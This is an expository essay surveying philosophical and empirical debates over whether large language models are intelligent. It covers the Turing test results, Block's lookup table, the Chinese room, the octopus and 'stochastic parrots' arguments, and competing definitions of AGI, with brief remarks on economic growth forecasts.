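# Are large language models intelligent, and what follows for the economy if they are not?

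## What does it mean to ask whether a language model is intelligent?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then, in most cases, trained further to follow instructions, reason in steps and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems are intelligent. Some hold that the models already have general intelligence, meaning competence across many kinds of cognitive task, including unfamiliar ones. Others hold that they are powerful tools without understanding, more like the printing press or a market than a mind. The disagreement matters for the economy because the most dramatic growth forecasts depend on machines that can do the thinking of scientists and engineers.

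Some of this is a dispute about facts. A good deal of it, though, comes from people using the word "intelligent" in different senses.

### How a language model comes about

Training starts with a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives an example in which "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's billions of parameters so that the network would give a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody labels the text or tells the network what it is about. A mechanism called attention lets each token's representation draw on the tokens before it, so that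 "bat" in a passage about baseball can lose its associations with animals. Engineers had previously built a separate system for each task. Many researchers were surprised that networks trained this way on enough text could handle a vast range of tasks.

After this stage, the network continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Developers therefore train it on examples of instructions with suitable responses. People then rate its outputs, and further training makes the kind they prefer more frequent. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics or coding problem, a program checks which ones succeed, and training makes the reasoning that led to success more likely. This stage matters for the dispute because it trains the model to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations of someone's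 text.

Developers also turn models into agents by adding software that carries out a model's commands, such as searching the web or changing a file, and returns the results to it. The model can then work through many steps towards a goal. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that evaluators should judge this whole system, because the bare model is an increasingly poor guide to how the product will perform. The paper concedes that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

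In 2025 language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The strongest models of late 2026 have gone well beyond contest problems. They work on research mathematics and carry out long software jobs as agents.

### Four accounts of intelligence

The oldest account still in use is a game that Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* instead of a definition. He thought that defining "think" by ordinary usage would turn the question "Can machines think?" into an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Typing hides looks and voices, and the interrogator may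 bring up anything, such as a sonnet, a sum or a chess position. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes.

In Turing's imitation game, conversation that holds up under questioning is evidence of intelligence, but losing the game proves little. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and such a machine could lose.

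How much passing a Turing test proves depends on the judge. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's contrast between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". An ordinary user who chats with a language model without trying to catch it out in effect passes it. An expert who knows where such systems go wrong may still tell it from a person. Rapaport concludes that there is no single Turing test, and that it is better to ask whether a system consistently passes many such tests before many judges.

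Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure of intelligence that did not depend on human judges or on similarity to humans. They took experts' informal definitions and summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They define an environment as anything that gives an agent observations and rewards in response to its actions, such as chess or a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads.

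Their formula runs as follows. For each environment that a computer could simulate, take the total reward that the agent can expect to collect, on a scale that never exceeds 1. Multiply it by a weight that is larger the simpler the environment is. Then add up the results over all environments. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the expected reward. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves that environment's weight.

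The weights express Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already reward following this rule. After 2, 4, 6, 8 the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to the razor. The objection is serious because without the razor nothing obvious fixes the weights, and different weights can rank the same two agents differently. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula is also a definition, not a test. For a language model, the evidence of intelligence would be success across a wide range of tasks, however the model acquired its skill.

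François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a system's intelligence depends on how it acquired its skills. Developers can produce any level of skill at a known task, he says, either by writing the solution into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. In his example, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one could master any video game given enough data, yet it would have almost no ability to generalise. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks, allowing for how far those tasks differ from what it has met before.

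To measure this, he built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require only basic knowledge that people are more or less born with. A model scores by learning an unfamiliar task from little experience. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. The paper describes the opposite risk in definitions based on performance, which can be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them.

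The remaining account defines intelligence by comparison with humans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, whose formula appears above, coined it independently in 2001. Definitions differ in which tasks they include. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) compares the definition given by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, which covers "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", with OpenAI's, which refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The paper objects that OpenAI's definition covers only a subset of tasks. A system could meet it and still be poor at much of what people do without pay.

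In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten broad abilities and weight them equally, so that brilliance in mathematics cannot make up for an inability to retain anything new. On this account, the evidence is a profile of scores compared with those of people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" names no definite standard, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This makes the comparison definite, but it also makes the threshold a convention.

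Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, illustrates how these accounts judge a machine. It would lose Turing's game because it could not answer a question about, say, a sonnet. Legg and Hutter give it a very low score, below that of a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded, because the crude learner earns some reward in almost every environment and Deep Blue does so only in chess. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but engineers would have to reprogram Deep Blue. Chollet credits the intelligence to those engineers and compares this kind of program to the ink and paper used to write down a proof. By the AGI standard, Deep Blue is superhuman at chess but cannot do other tasks.

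So the answer is no under all four, but they diverge once the machine gains more skills. Suppose engineers add go, then tax law, then French, and eventually thousands of skills, each through hand-written rules or large amounts of data. An interrogator would find it harder to tell the machine from a person, Legg and Hutter's sum would rise, and fewer human tasks would remain out of reach. Chollet would still judge the machine unintelligent as long as it could not learn the next skill efficiently on its own. Language models are close to this case because they have trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Two people can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test results in good faith, depending on whether they count skills or consider how much data and programming each skill took.

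### Understanding, generality and accomplishment

Three narrower questions are more useful than "Is it intelligent?" Does the model understand what words or situations are about, or does it only produce fitting responses? How general are its abilities? What can it accomplish? The answers can differ. A pocket calculator, for example, understands nothing and does only one kind of thing, but it does a lot of useful work.

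In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue for separating generality from intelligence in any deeper sense. They define generality as performance across a range of tasks, which researchers can measure. Attributing this performance to an inner trait called intelligence requires a further assumption, which they think evaluation can do without. They also found that a model with a higher score on ARC was not necessarily better on LMArena, a benchmark of human preferences. This comparison, which covers models up to 2025, shows that the two benchmarks can rank models differently, but it does not rule out an inner trait.

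A system's generality also does not determine what it can accomplish. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues want separate trials on real work before anyone deploys a system. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) observed in *The Singularity* that understanding might not matter for the consequences, since systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent".

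Whether a system is conscious, that is, whether it has any experiences, is a further question. Turing discussed a lecture by a Professor Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this standard, a person could be sure only of their own thinking, and that we get by on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He accepted that consciousness was mysterious but thought we could judge how a machine does in the imitation game without solving the mystery. The "Levels of AGI" framework, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, also makes performance the criterion and does not require consciousness. Conversely, a newborn baby may feel pain but cannot do algebra, so a model's success at algebra does not settle whether it feels anything. Some philosophers do tie understanding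 to consciousness, and for them those two questions are harder to separate.

### The intelligence explosion and ordinary growth

The boldest economic forecasts go back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he guessed that the first one would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". In the version on Bookmate, an e-book site, that sentence continues with a proviso that the machine be "docile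 enough to tell us how to keep it" under control, which Chalmers leaves out when he quotes the passage. Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only the design of machines.

Forecasters often define "transformative AI" as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In the United States, gross domestic product (GDP) per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. GDP is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. At 2 percent growth, income per person doubles every 35 years and rises about twentyfold over 150 years. At 20 percent, output would double in under four years.

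Output can grow because more people work or because they have more machines and buildings. Economists attribute the rest of the growth to total factor productivity (TFP). They cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth as a remainder. If output grows by 3 percent, and additional labour and capital account for 2 points of that, TFP has grown by 1 percent. This remainder includes the effects of inventions and better organisation, but also measurement errors. A new data centre counts as capital. If AI lets the same people produce more with the same equipment, the gain appears in TFP. A boom in data-centre construction can therefore raise GDP for several years while TFP barely moves.

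## What is the case that they already have general intelligence?

The best-known argument that current language models have general intelligence is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026). It concludes that they are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, both philosophers, wrote it with Mikhail Belkin, who works on machine learning, and Leon Bergen, who works on linguistics. All four teach at the University of California San Diego. An earlier essay in the magazine Noema, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, made the same claim. It compared language models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that now counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later ones are far faster and more reliable.

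### The argument

Chen and colleagues start from the usual standard for AGI, almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They ask for breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think clear cases are enough to go on: people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator lacks it. The argument then goes roughly like this:

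1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they behave. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check that she understands. We talk to her, watch her solve problems and draw a conclusion.
2. In doing so we don't demand perfection, mastery of every field or revolutionary discoveries, because hardly anyone would qualify. Nor should we demand a human kind of brain.
3. The behaviour of current language models meets the standard that we apply to people, and in some ways exceeds it.
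4. So we should draw the same conclusion about the models, unless we are willing to hold them to a stricter standard than each other.

The first step uses what philosophers call inference to the best explanation. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes this as inferring the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. Rain is a good explanation of a wet lawn, though someone may have run a sprinkler. Likewise, intelligence is a good explanation of a colleague's sensible conversation. Most of the serious criticism of Chen and colleagues is about whether intelligence is also the best explanation when a machine produces the conversation.

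Some critics object to the definition itself. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, calls it circular, since a "cognitive" task is usually just one that takes intelligence. He also finds it too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal, because a good imitation of intelligence would satisfy it. A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), makes the milder objection that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so models have it in one sense and not in another. That seems right, but it weakens Chen and colleagues' case less than it might appear to, because they can restate their conclusion as a claim about how many of these abilities the models now have.

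### The evidence, and the Turing test result

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels of increasing difficulty, according to Erika Johnson's summary for their university. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation good enough to pass a Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific work, which few people ever do. In February 2026, they placed the leading models at the expert level.

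They could cite an experiment at their own university as evidence of conversational ability. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen of the *Nature* article.) In each game, an interrogator spent five minutes exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then had to say which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and doesn't pretend to know much. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules.

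| System | Picked as the human by students | By Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators were right 27 percent of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona, well below the 70 percent maximum Turing predicted. The year before, the same researchers had run an easier version in which the interrogator spoke to only one party. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 percent of conversations, and judged real people to be human in 67 percent (Jones and Bergen, 2024, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*).

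The 73 percent figure is odd, though, because a perfect imitation of a person would win only half the games. If a machine wins nearly three quarters of them, interrogators can tell it from a person but mistake which is which. They probably had a mistaken picture of how machines talk. Some judged ELIZA human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. The persona's slang and professed ignorance exploit the same expectations. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't fully explain the result, since the model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. They also see little point in separating the model's performance from the prompt writer's, because adapting to a prompt is part of what makes the models flexible.

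A bigger limitation is that the interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. The experiment is good evidence that a model can pass for a human stranger in a short chat. The case for general intelligence has to rest mostly on the expert level, where the problems are hard and a charming manner does not help.

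### Four objections and the answers to them

Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not form independent goals, and that even agents usually act only once a user has given them a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. An Oracle of Delphi that answered accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, finds it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in novel situations and pursuing them adaptively, which he thinks the oracle example hardly addresses. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* gives a reason to agree with him. In an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent system has to work out what is worth doing. On this view, a system that can't do this only offers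 options, and the general intelligence belongs to the user who chooses among them.

The menu is a poor description of current agents. When someone asks an agent to find a fault in a large program, the agent chooses the steps and tries another approach if the first fails. It lacks ultimate goals of its own, which another commenter on Leiter Reports suggests is partly a product decision, because companies want predictable systems. Whether intelligence includes having ultimate goals seems to be mostly a matter of definition, though a person can spend a whole career on other people's projects and be brilliant at them.

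**Embodiment.** Chen and colleagues call the demand that intelligence have a body an anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would ascribe intelligence to an alien communicating by radio or to a brain in a vat, and add that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, pointed out an inconsistency. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, and some of what humans do with their minds involves controlling their bodies. By that definition, the alien might be intelligent but would not have *general* intelligence. They could reply that motor control isn't a cognitive task, or that it falls outside the "almost all" in their definition. Either way, they would be deciding which human abilities count, and a critic could decide differently.

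Conner's version of the objection is harder to dismiss as bias. He argues that people who insist on a body do so because intelligence requires receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it, which plenty of non-human animals do. He notes that Hawking had a body and acted on the world throughout his life. This objection was stronger against chatbots than against agents, which run a command, receive the result and adjust. But agents' environment is mostly files and web pages, so the objection still partly applies to physical tasks.

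Language models sometimes "hallucinate", meaning that they state falsehoods with complete confidence. Chen and colleagues say that this is becoming less common, and that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that this comparison uses "hallucinate" in two different senses. In her view, the model picks the wrong statistical correlate, so it can make mistakes quite unlike human ones. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable.

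Strange errors do not show that a system lacks general competence. Keller and Eisenmann point out that one can infer the complete absence of a capacity from particular failures only if the capacity is all or nothing, and human cognitive capacities vary by degree. But Freschi's point matters for the inference to the best explanation, because a system that fails in unfamiliar ways may well succeed in unfamiliar ways too, which would make its successes weaker evidence that it does what people do.

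Children learn concepts from a few examples, while models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. Freschi replies that the disparity between an infant and a language model is of a different order, and that the easiest explanation is that the infant recognises patterns while the model relies on the volume of data.

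The chess example is the weakest of the four answers. It shows only that the two masters have equal skill. Most people would still say that the one who needed a year had more talent for the game, and Chollet defines intelligence as that kind of efficiency in learning. Chen and colleagues can reject his definition, but the example gives no reason to do so.

### The look-up table

The most important objection concerns whether behaviour is evidence of intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block tried to refute the view that intelligence is just the ability to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Suppose a large team writes down every one in which at least one party's contributions make sense, perhaps imitating a particular person to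 keep the answers convincing. A simple machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

This machine would answer every question sensibly for an hour. Yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learned how he did it would stop admiring his chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

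He does not require *human* processing. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they turned out to think by quite different mechanisms. He also accepts that a machine equipped by its makers to learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, not just theirs. He rules out only systems whose processing is far too simple.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, applied the table to Chen and colleagues' argument in a comment that appeared on both Daily Nous and Leiter Reports. He accepts that we infer other people's intelligence as the best explanation of their behaviour, but he says such an inference has to take account of everything we know, including what produced the behaviour. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If you knew that many people were making convincing fake fruit, a glance would no longer be enough.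 Similarly, we know that another person has a human brain and isn't reading the answers off a phone, and we know that engineers built the language model. He argues that treating the two differently is therefore sound reasoning about evidence rather than bias. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, because it presumably evolved somewhat as we did.

The best reply is that no such table could exist. Block estimates that there are around 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's test needs a hundred such sentences. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, works out how long a test a memorising machine could pass, given the size of its storage and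 how densely it can hold information. The Llama model in the 2025 Turing test has 405 billion parameters, so on Block's figures there are about 2,500 sensible twenty-word opening sentences for every parameter. The model can't be storing a reply to each, so it has to work replies out, and it can do this well for so many different inputs only by using regularities that hold across them.

Block replies that his target was a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition, however large it would have to be. He adds that anyone who requires the system to be compact has already accepted that internal processing matters. Both points are correct, but they don't undermine Chen and colleagues' argument, which only needs behaviour to be good evidence of intelligence in the actual world, not proof of it. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim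 That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, even doubts that the table must be unintelligent. He argues that if cognitive scientists ever had a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table of all its possible replies, and it isn't obvious that the conversion would remove the intelligence. Block would presumably say that it does, since he thinks the table would be just as stupid if it had come about by a cosmic accident.

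Maudlin replies that the argument from size was always irrelevant. Once we know that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, he says, how large it must be is an open question. He adds that language models have proved it need not be larger than the visible universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about. The table shows that *one* unintelligent method would work, and the arithmetic shows that language models don't use it. Another unintelligent method might be available. Block imagined a hybrid of a smaller table and a bag of conversational tricks, and many critics take a language model to be roughly a much more sophisticated system of that kind.

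Maudlin's general point survives, however, and it applies especially to language models because they learned from what people wrote. A system trained to continue sensible prose would be expected to produce it whether or not the system is intelligent. The same prose would be far more impressive from an alien that had never seen a human text. So success on problems whose answers nobody had written down should count most as evidence. Commenters on Leiter Reports disagree about how much of this success there is. One argues that the models can only interpolate between examples, and adds that most human work, including science, is interpolation too. Another replies that the distinction between interpolating and going beyond the examples breaks down when inputs vary in so many dimensions, because nearly every new input then lies outside the examples. That commenter also finds it very hard to explain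 the olympiad results as interpolation, because the models had practised on large numbers of problems with checkable answers. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 strengthen this reply considerably.

### Natural minds and built systems

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) takes the point about causes further, objecting that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs. The human mind is a natural phenomenon whose workings we don't fully understand, and our concept of intelligence comes from it. Engineers built language models by statistically optimising them to predict tokens. Vannacci argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without appealing to intelligence. On this view, establishing artificial general intelligence would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully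 explain.

He is right that we know much more about the origin of the models. But we can know how engineers trained a network without knowing what it does when it solves a problem. Vannacci grants that the models' internal complexity makes their steps hard to retrace, and Leon Bergen, quoted by Johnson, says "we do not understand why we were successful". The demand at the end of the letter is also too strong. If the brain is a physical system, a complete account of its neurons would explain everything a person does without using the word "intelligence", but we would not conclude that people lack intelligence. An explanation of behavior by its mechanism and an explanation by intelligence can both be true.

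Feser avoids this difficulty by denying that the question is about explanations. Stage magicians use methods that can only simulate magic, he says, so nobody needs to weigh hypotheses about whether their magic is real. He argues that computers likewise respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meanings, so better engineering only makes the simulation more convincing. If he is right, no behaviour could be evidence that the models are intelligent. But his argument depends entirely on the premise that symbol processing can't amount to understanding, which is the conclusion of John Searle's Chinese room argument and needs its own defence.

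### What follows if the argument is sound

If Chen and colleagues are right, language models are competent across a very wide range of cognitive tasks, often at the level of an expert, and this competence comes from more than stored answers. That would rule out the view that the models are narrow tools like chess programs, or that gullible users only imagine their success.

The case for general intelligence doesn't settle whether the models understand anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a model does from whether its internal processes deserve names such as "understanding" and "thinking". Chen and colleagues argue almost entirely from what models do. They answer critics who say that language models lack a model of the world by arguing that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. Someone who thinks that understanding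 takes more than correct predictions will accept that the models are competent but not that they have minds.

The economic consequences are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders confuse intelligence with profitability, and they don't require perfect reliability or instant learning for general intelligence, though an employer may need both. A system could therefore meet their standard and still be unable to take over a job where one confident mistake is very expensive, or where the work changes every week and nobody writes the changes down.

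## What is the case that they do not understand or think?

Feser's premise, that computers respond to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings, goes back to an argument in the philosopher John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. No program at the time could hold a decent conversation, but Searle supposed that one could and argued that it still wouldn't understand what was said.

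### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He has a rule book in English that tells him which Chinese symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. The book is so good that his answers match a native speaker's, and the people outside believe that someone in the room understands Chinese. Searle still understands none of it, though he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program. He concludes that running a program, however clever, can't be enough for understanding.

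The best-known answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. In the room Searle does the job of a processor, and nobody thinks a processor understands Chinese. If anything understands, it is the whole system of man, rule book and notes. Searle responded that he could memorise the book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would be running a second mind whose knowledge he can't reach, so his honest denial that he understands Chinese would apply only to his own mind.

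Neither side can prove its point, because both rely on intuitions about a very strange case, which is even stranger for a language model. Llama 3.1, the 405-billion-parameter model in the 2025 Turing test, needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce one token, which may be only a fragment of a word. A clerk doing one operation a second without sleep would take about 25,000 years to produce that token, so it is hard to trust anyone's intuition about what such an arrangement would or wouldn't understand.

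Size alone doesn't answer Searle's argument, though. He thought that brains produce understanding through their biology, and he pointed out that a computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything. His opponents reply that a computer simulation of addition really does add. They disagree about whether understanding is more like digestion or addition, and the Chinese room argument doesn't settle that.

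### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, has no way to learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between the form and what a speaker intends to communicate. Their argument is about what a system can learn from text, not what programs can do in principle.

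In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting how one of the two will reply. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It handles small talk well. But when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fend it off with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies were useless.

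One reply is that words can refer to things the speaker has never encountered. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm", because other people in his language community could tell them apart. A language model takes its words from the same community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject this reply. They argue that outputs have literal meanings only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have.

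*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) takes the opposite view and discusses cases in which a doctor accidentally says something they didn't mean. Such slips suggest that words can have a meaning the speaker didn't intend on that occasion. But the doctor has many other intentions, and the two sides disagree about whether a chatbot has any. Even if a model's words get their meaning from a community, the model might not understand them. A railway timetable has meaning because of the people who wrote it and the people who read it, but the timetable doesn't understand anything.

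The other reply is that the premise is out of date. Bender and Koller's claim covers systems that learn from form alone, but many current models also process images, audio or video, and agents receive the results of their own actions. Research that Keller and Eisenmann review suggests why this might matter. The psychologist Tomer Ullman described to GPT-3.5 a transparent bag of popcorn with a misleading "chocolate" label, and the model often answered as if a person looking at the bag would not know what was inside. Other researchers found that spelling out what transparency implies removed many such errors. The model apparently lacked something that people see all the time and seldom write down, which favours the octopus argument, but the fact that more text could supply it does not.

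*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that richer training would not help. A world model is an internal representation of how the world is arranged and how it works. The paper calls it "a representation without a practice" and says its significance depends entirely on human interpretation. On this view, cameras and robots wouldn't help either. The objection is then no longer about training data, which makes it almost as hard to test as Searle's.

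### "It only predicts the next word"

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together according to how words usually combine, without reference to meaning. According to the paper, a language model doesn't mean to tell anyone anything and has no picture of the world or of what the reader is thinking, since its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". People often shorten this criticism to the claim that a language model only predicts the next word.

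Grzankowski, Keeling and two colleagues give the most systematic reply in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). Two of the four work at Google. The paper calls people who deny that language models have any mental states "deflationists" and people who accept that the models have some "inflationists". It argues that an explanation such as "it only predicts the next word" rules out a mental explanation only if the two compete and the first is better.

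As in the reply to Vannacci, the two descriptions can often both be true, because next-word prediction describes what training rewards, but not how the network achieves it. To continue "2 + 2 =" correctly, a network has to produce the sum, and to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", it has to produce the conclusion of a syllogism. It might recall the answer from memory or work it out, and the training objective is compatible with both.

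The deflationary explanation, that a model's outputs merely reflect its training, is not clearly better than one that credits the model with mental abilities. It fits every output equally well after the fact, whether brilliant or absurd, so it predicts none of them. By contrast, if a model can keep track of what other people believe, it should succeed on a range of related tests. Grzankowski and colleagues allow one important exception, for reports of feelings. Training on human descriptions of feelings may fully explain why a model produces such reports, so they are poor evidence that it has feelings.

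They also doubt that training prevents language models from representing a reader's mind. Developers adjust the models to produce what human raters prefer, and representing what readers want would help the models do this. This is a plausible guess, but it isn't evidence that the models have learned to do so.

A deflationist can instead point to models' odd failures. In an old riddle, a father dies in a crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says, "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer when users changed the story to say that the mother had died or that the surgeon was male. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to the Moses illusion. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah, and nobody concludes that they can't reason.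 The comparison is fair for an isolated failure, but if defenders explained away every failure this way, nothing could refute their theory. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently bad pattern of errors would count as strong evidence for the deflationist.

### The argument from rationality

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue from two premises. The first is that if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are by nature rational. The second is that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. It follows that ChatGPT doesn't think.

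They call a thinker rational if it mostly draws conclusions that its evidence supports, which leaves room for ordinary human error. They defend the second premise by asking what ChatGPT's evidence would be. If it has any beliefs to reason from, they argue, those beliefs are about statistical patterns among English words. Drawing a conclusion about Paris from those patterns would confuse the word "Paris" with the city. ChatGPT might reason correctly about words, but then it would at most be thinking about words.

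The second premise is weaker than it looks. Patterns in what people write are evidence about the world, and historians rely on them. A model's internal states may also represent things in the world, such as cities, and not just the words for them.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue against the first premise instead. A teacher who marks a student's inference as wrong doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. They say a bad inference is still an inference, and making inferences is thinking. So if language models were irrational in Stoljar and Zhang's sense, they would still be thinking, but badly.

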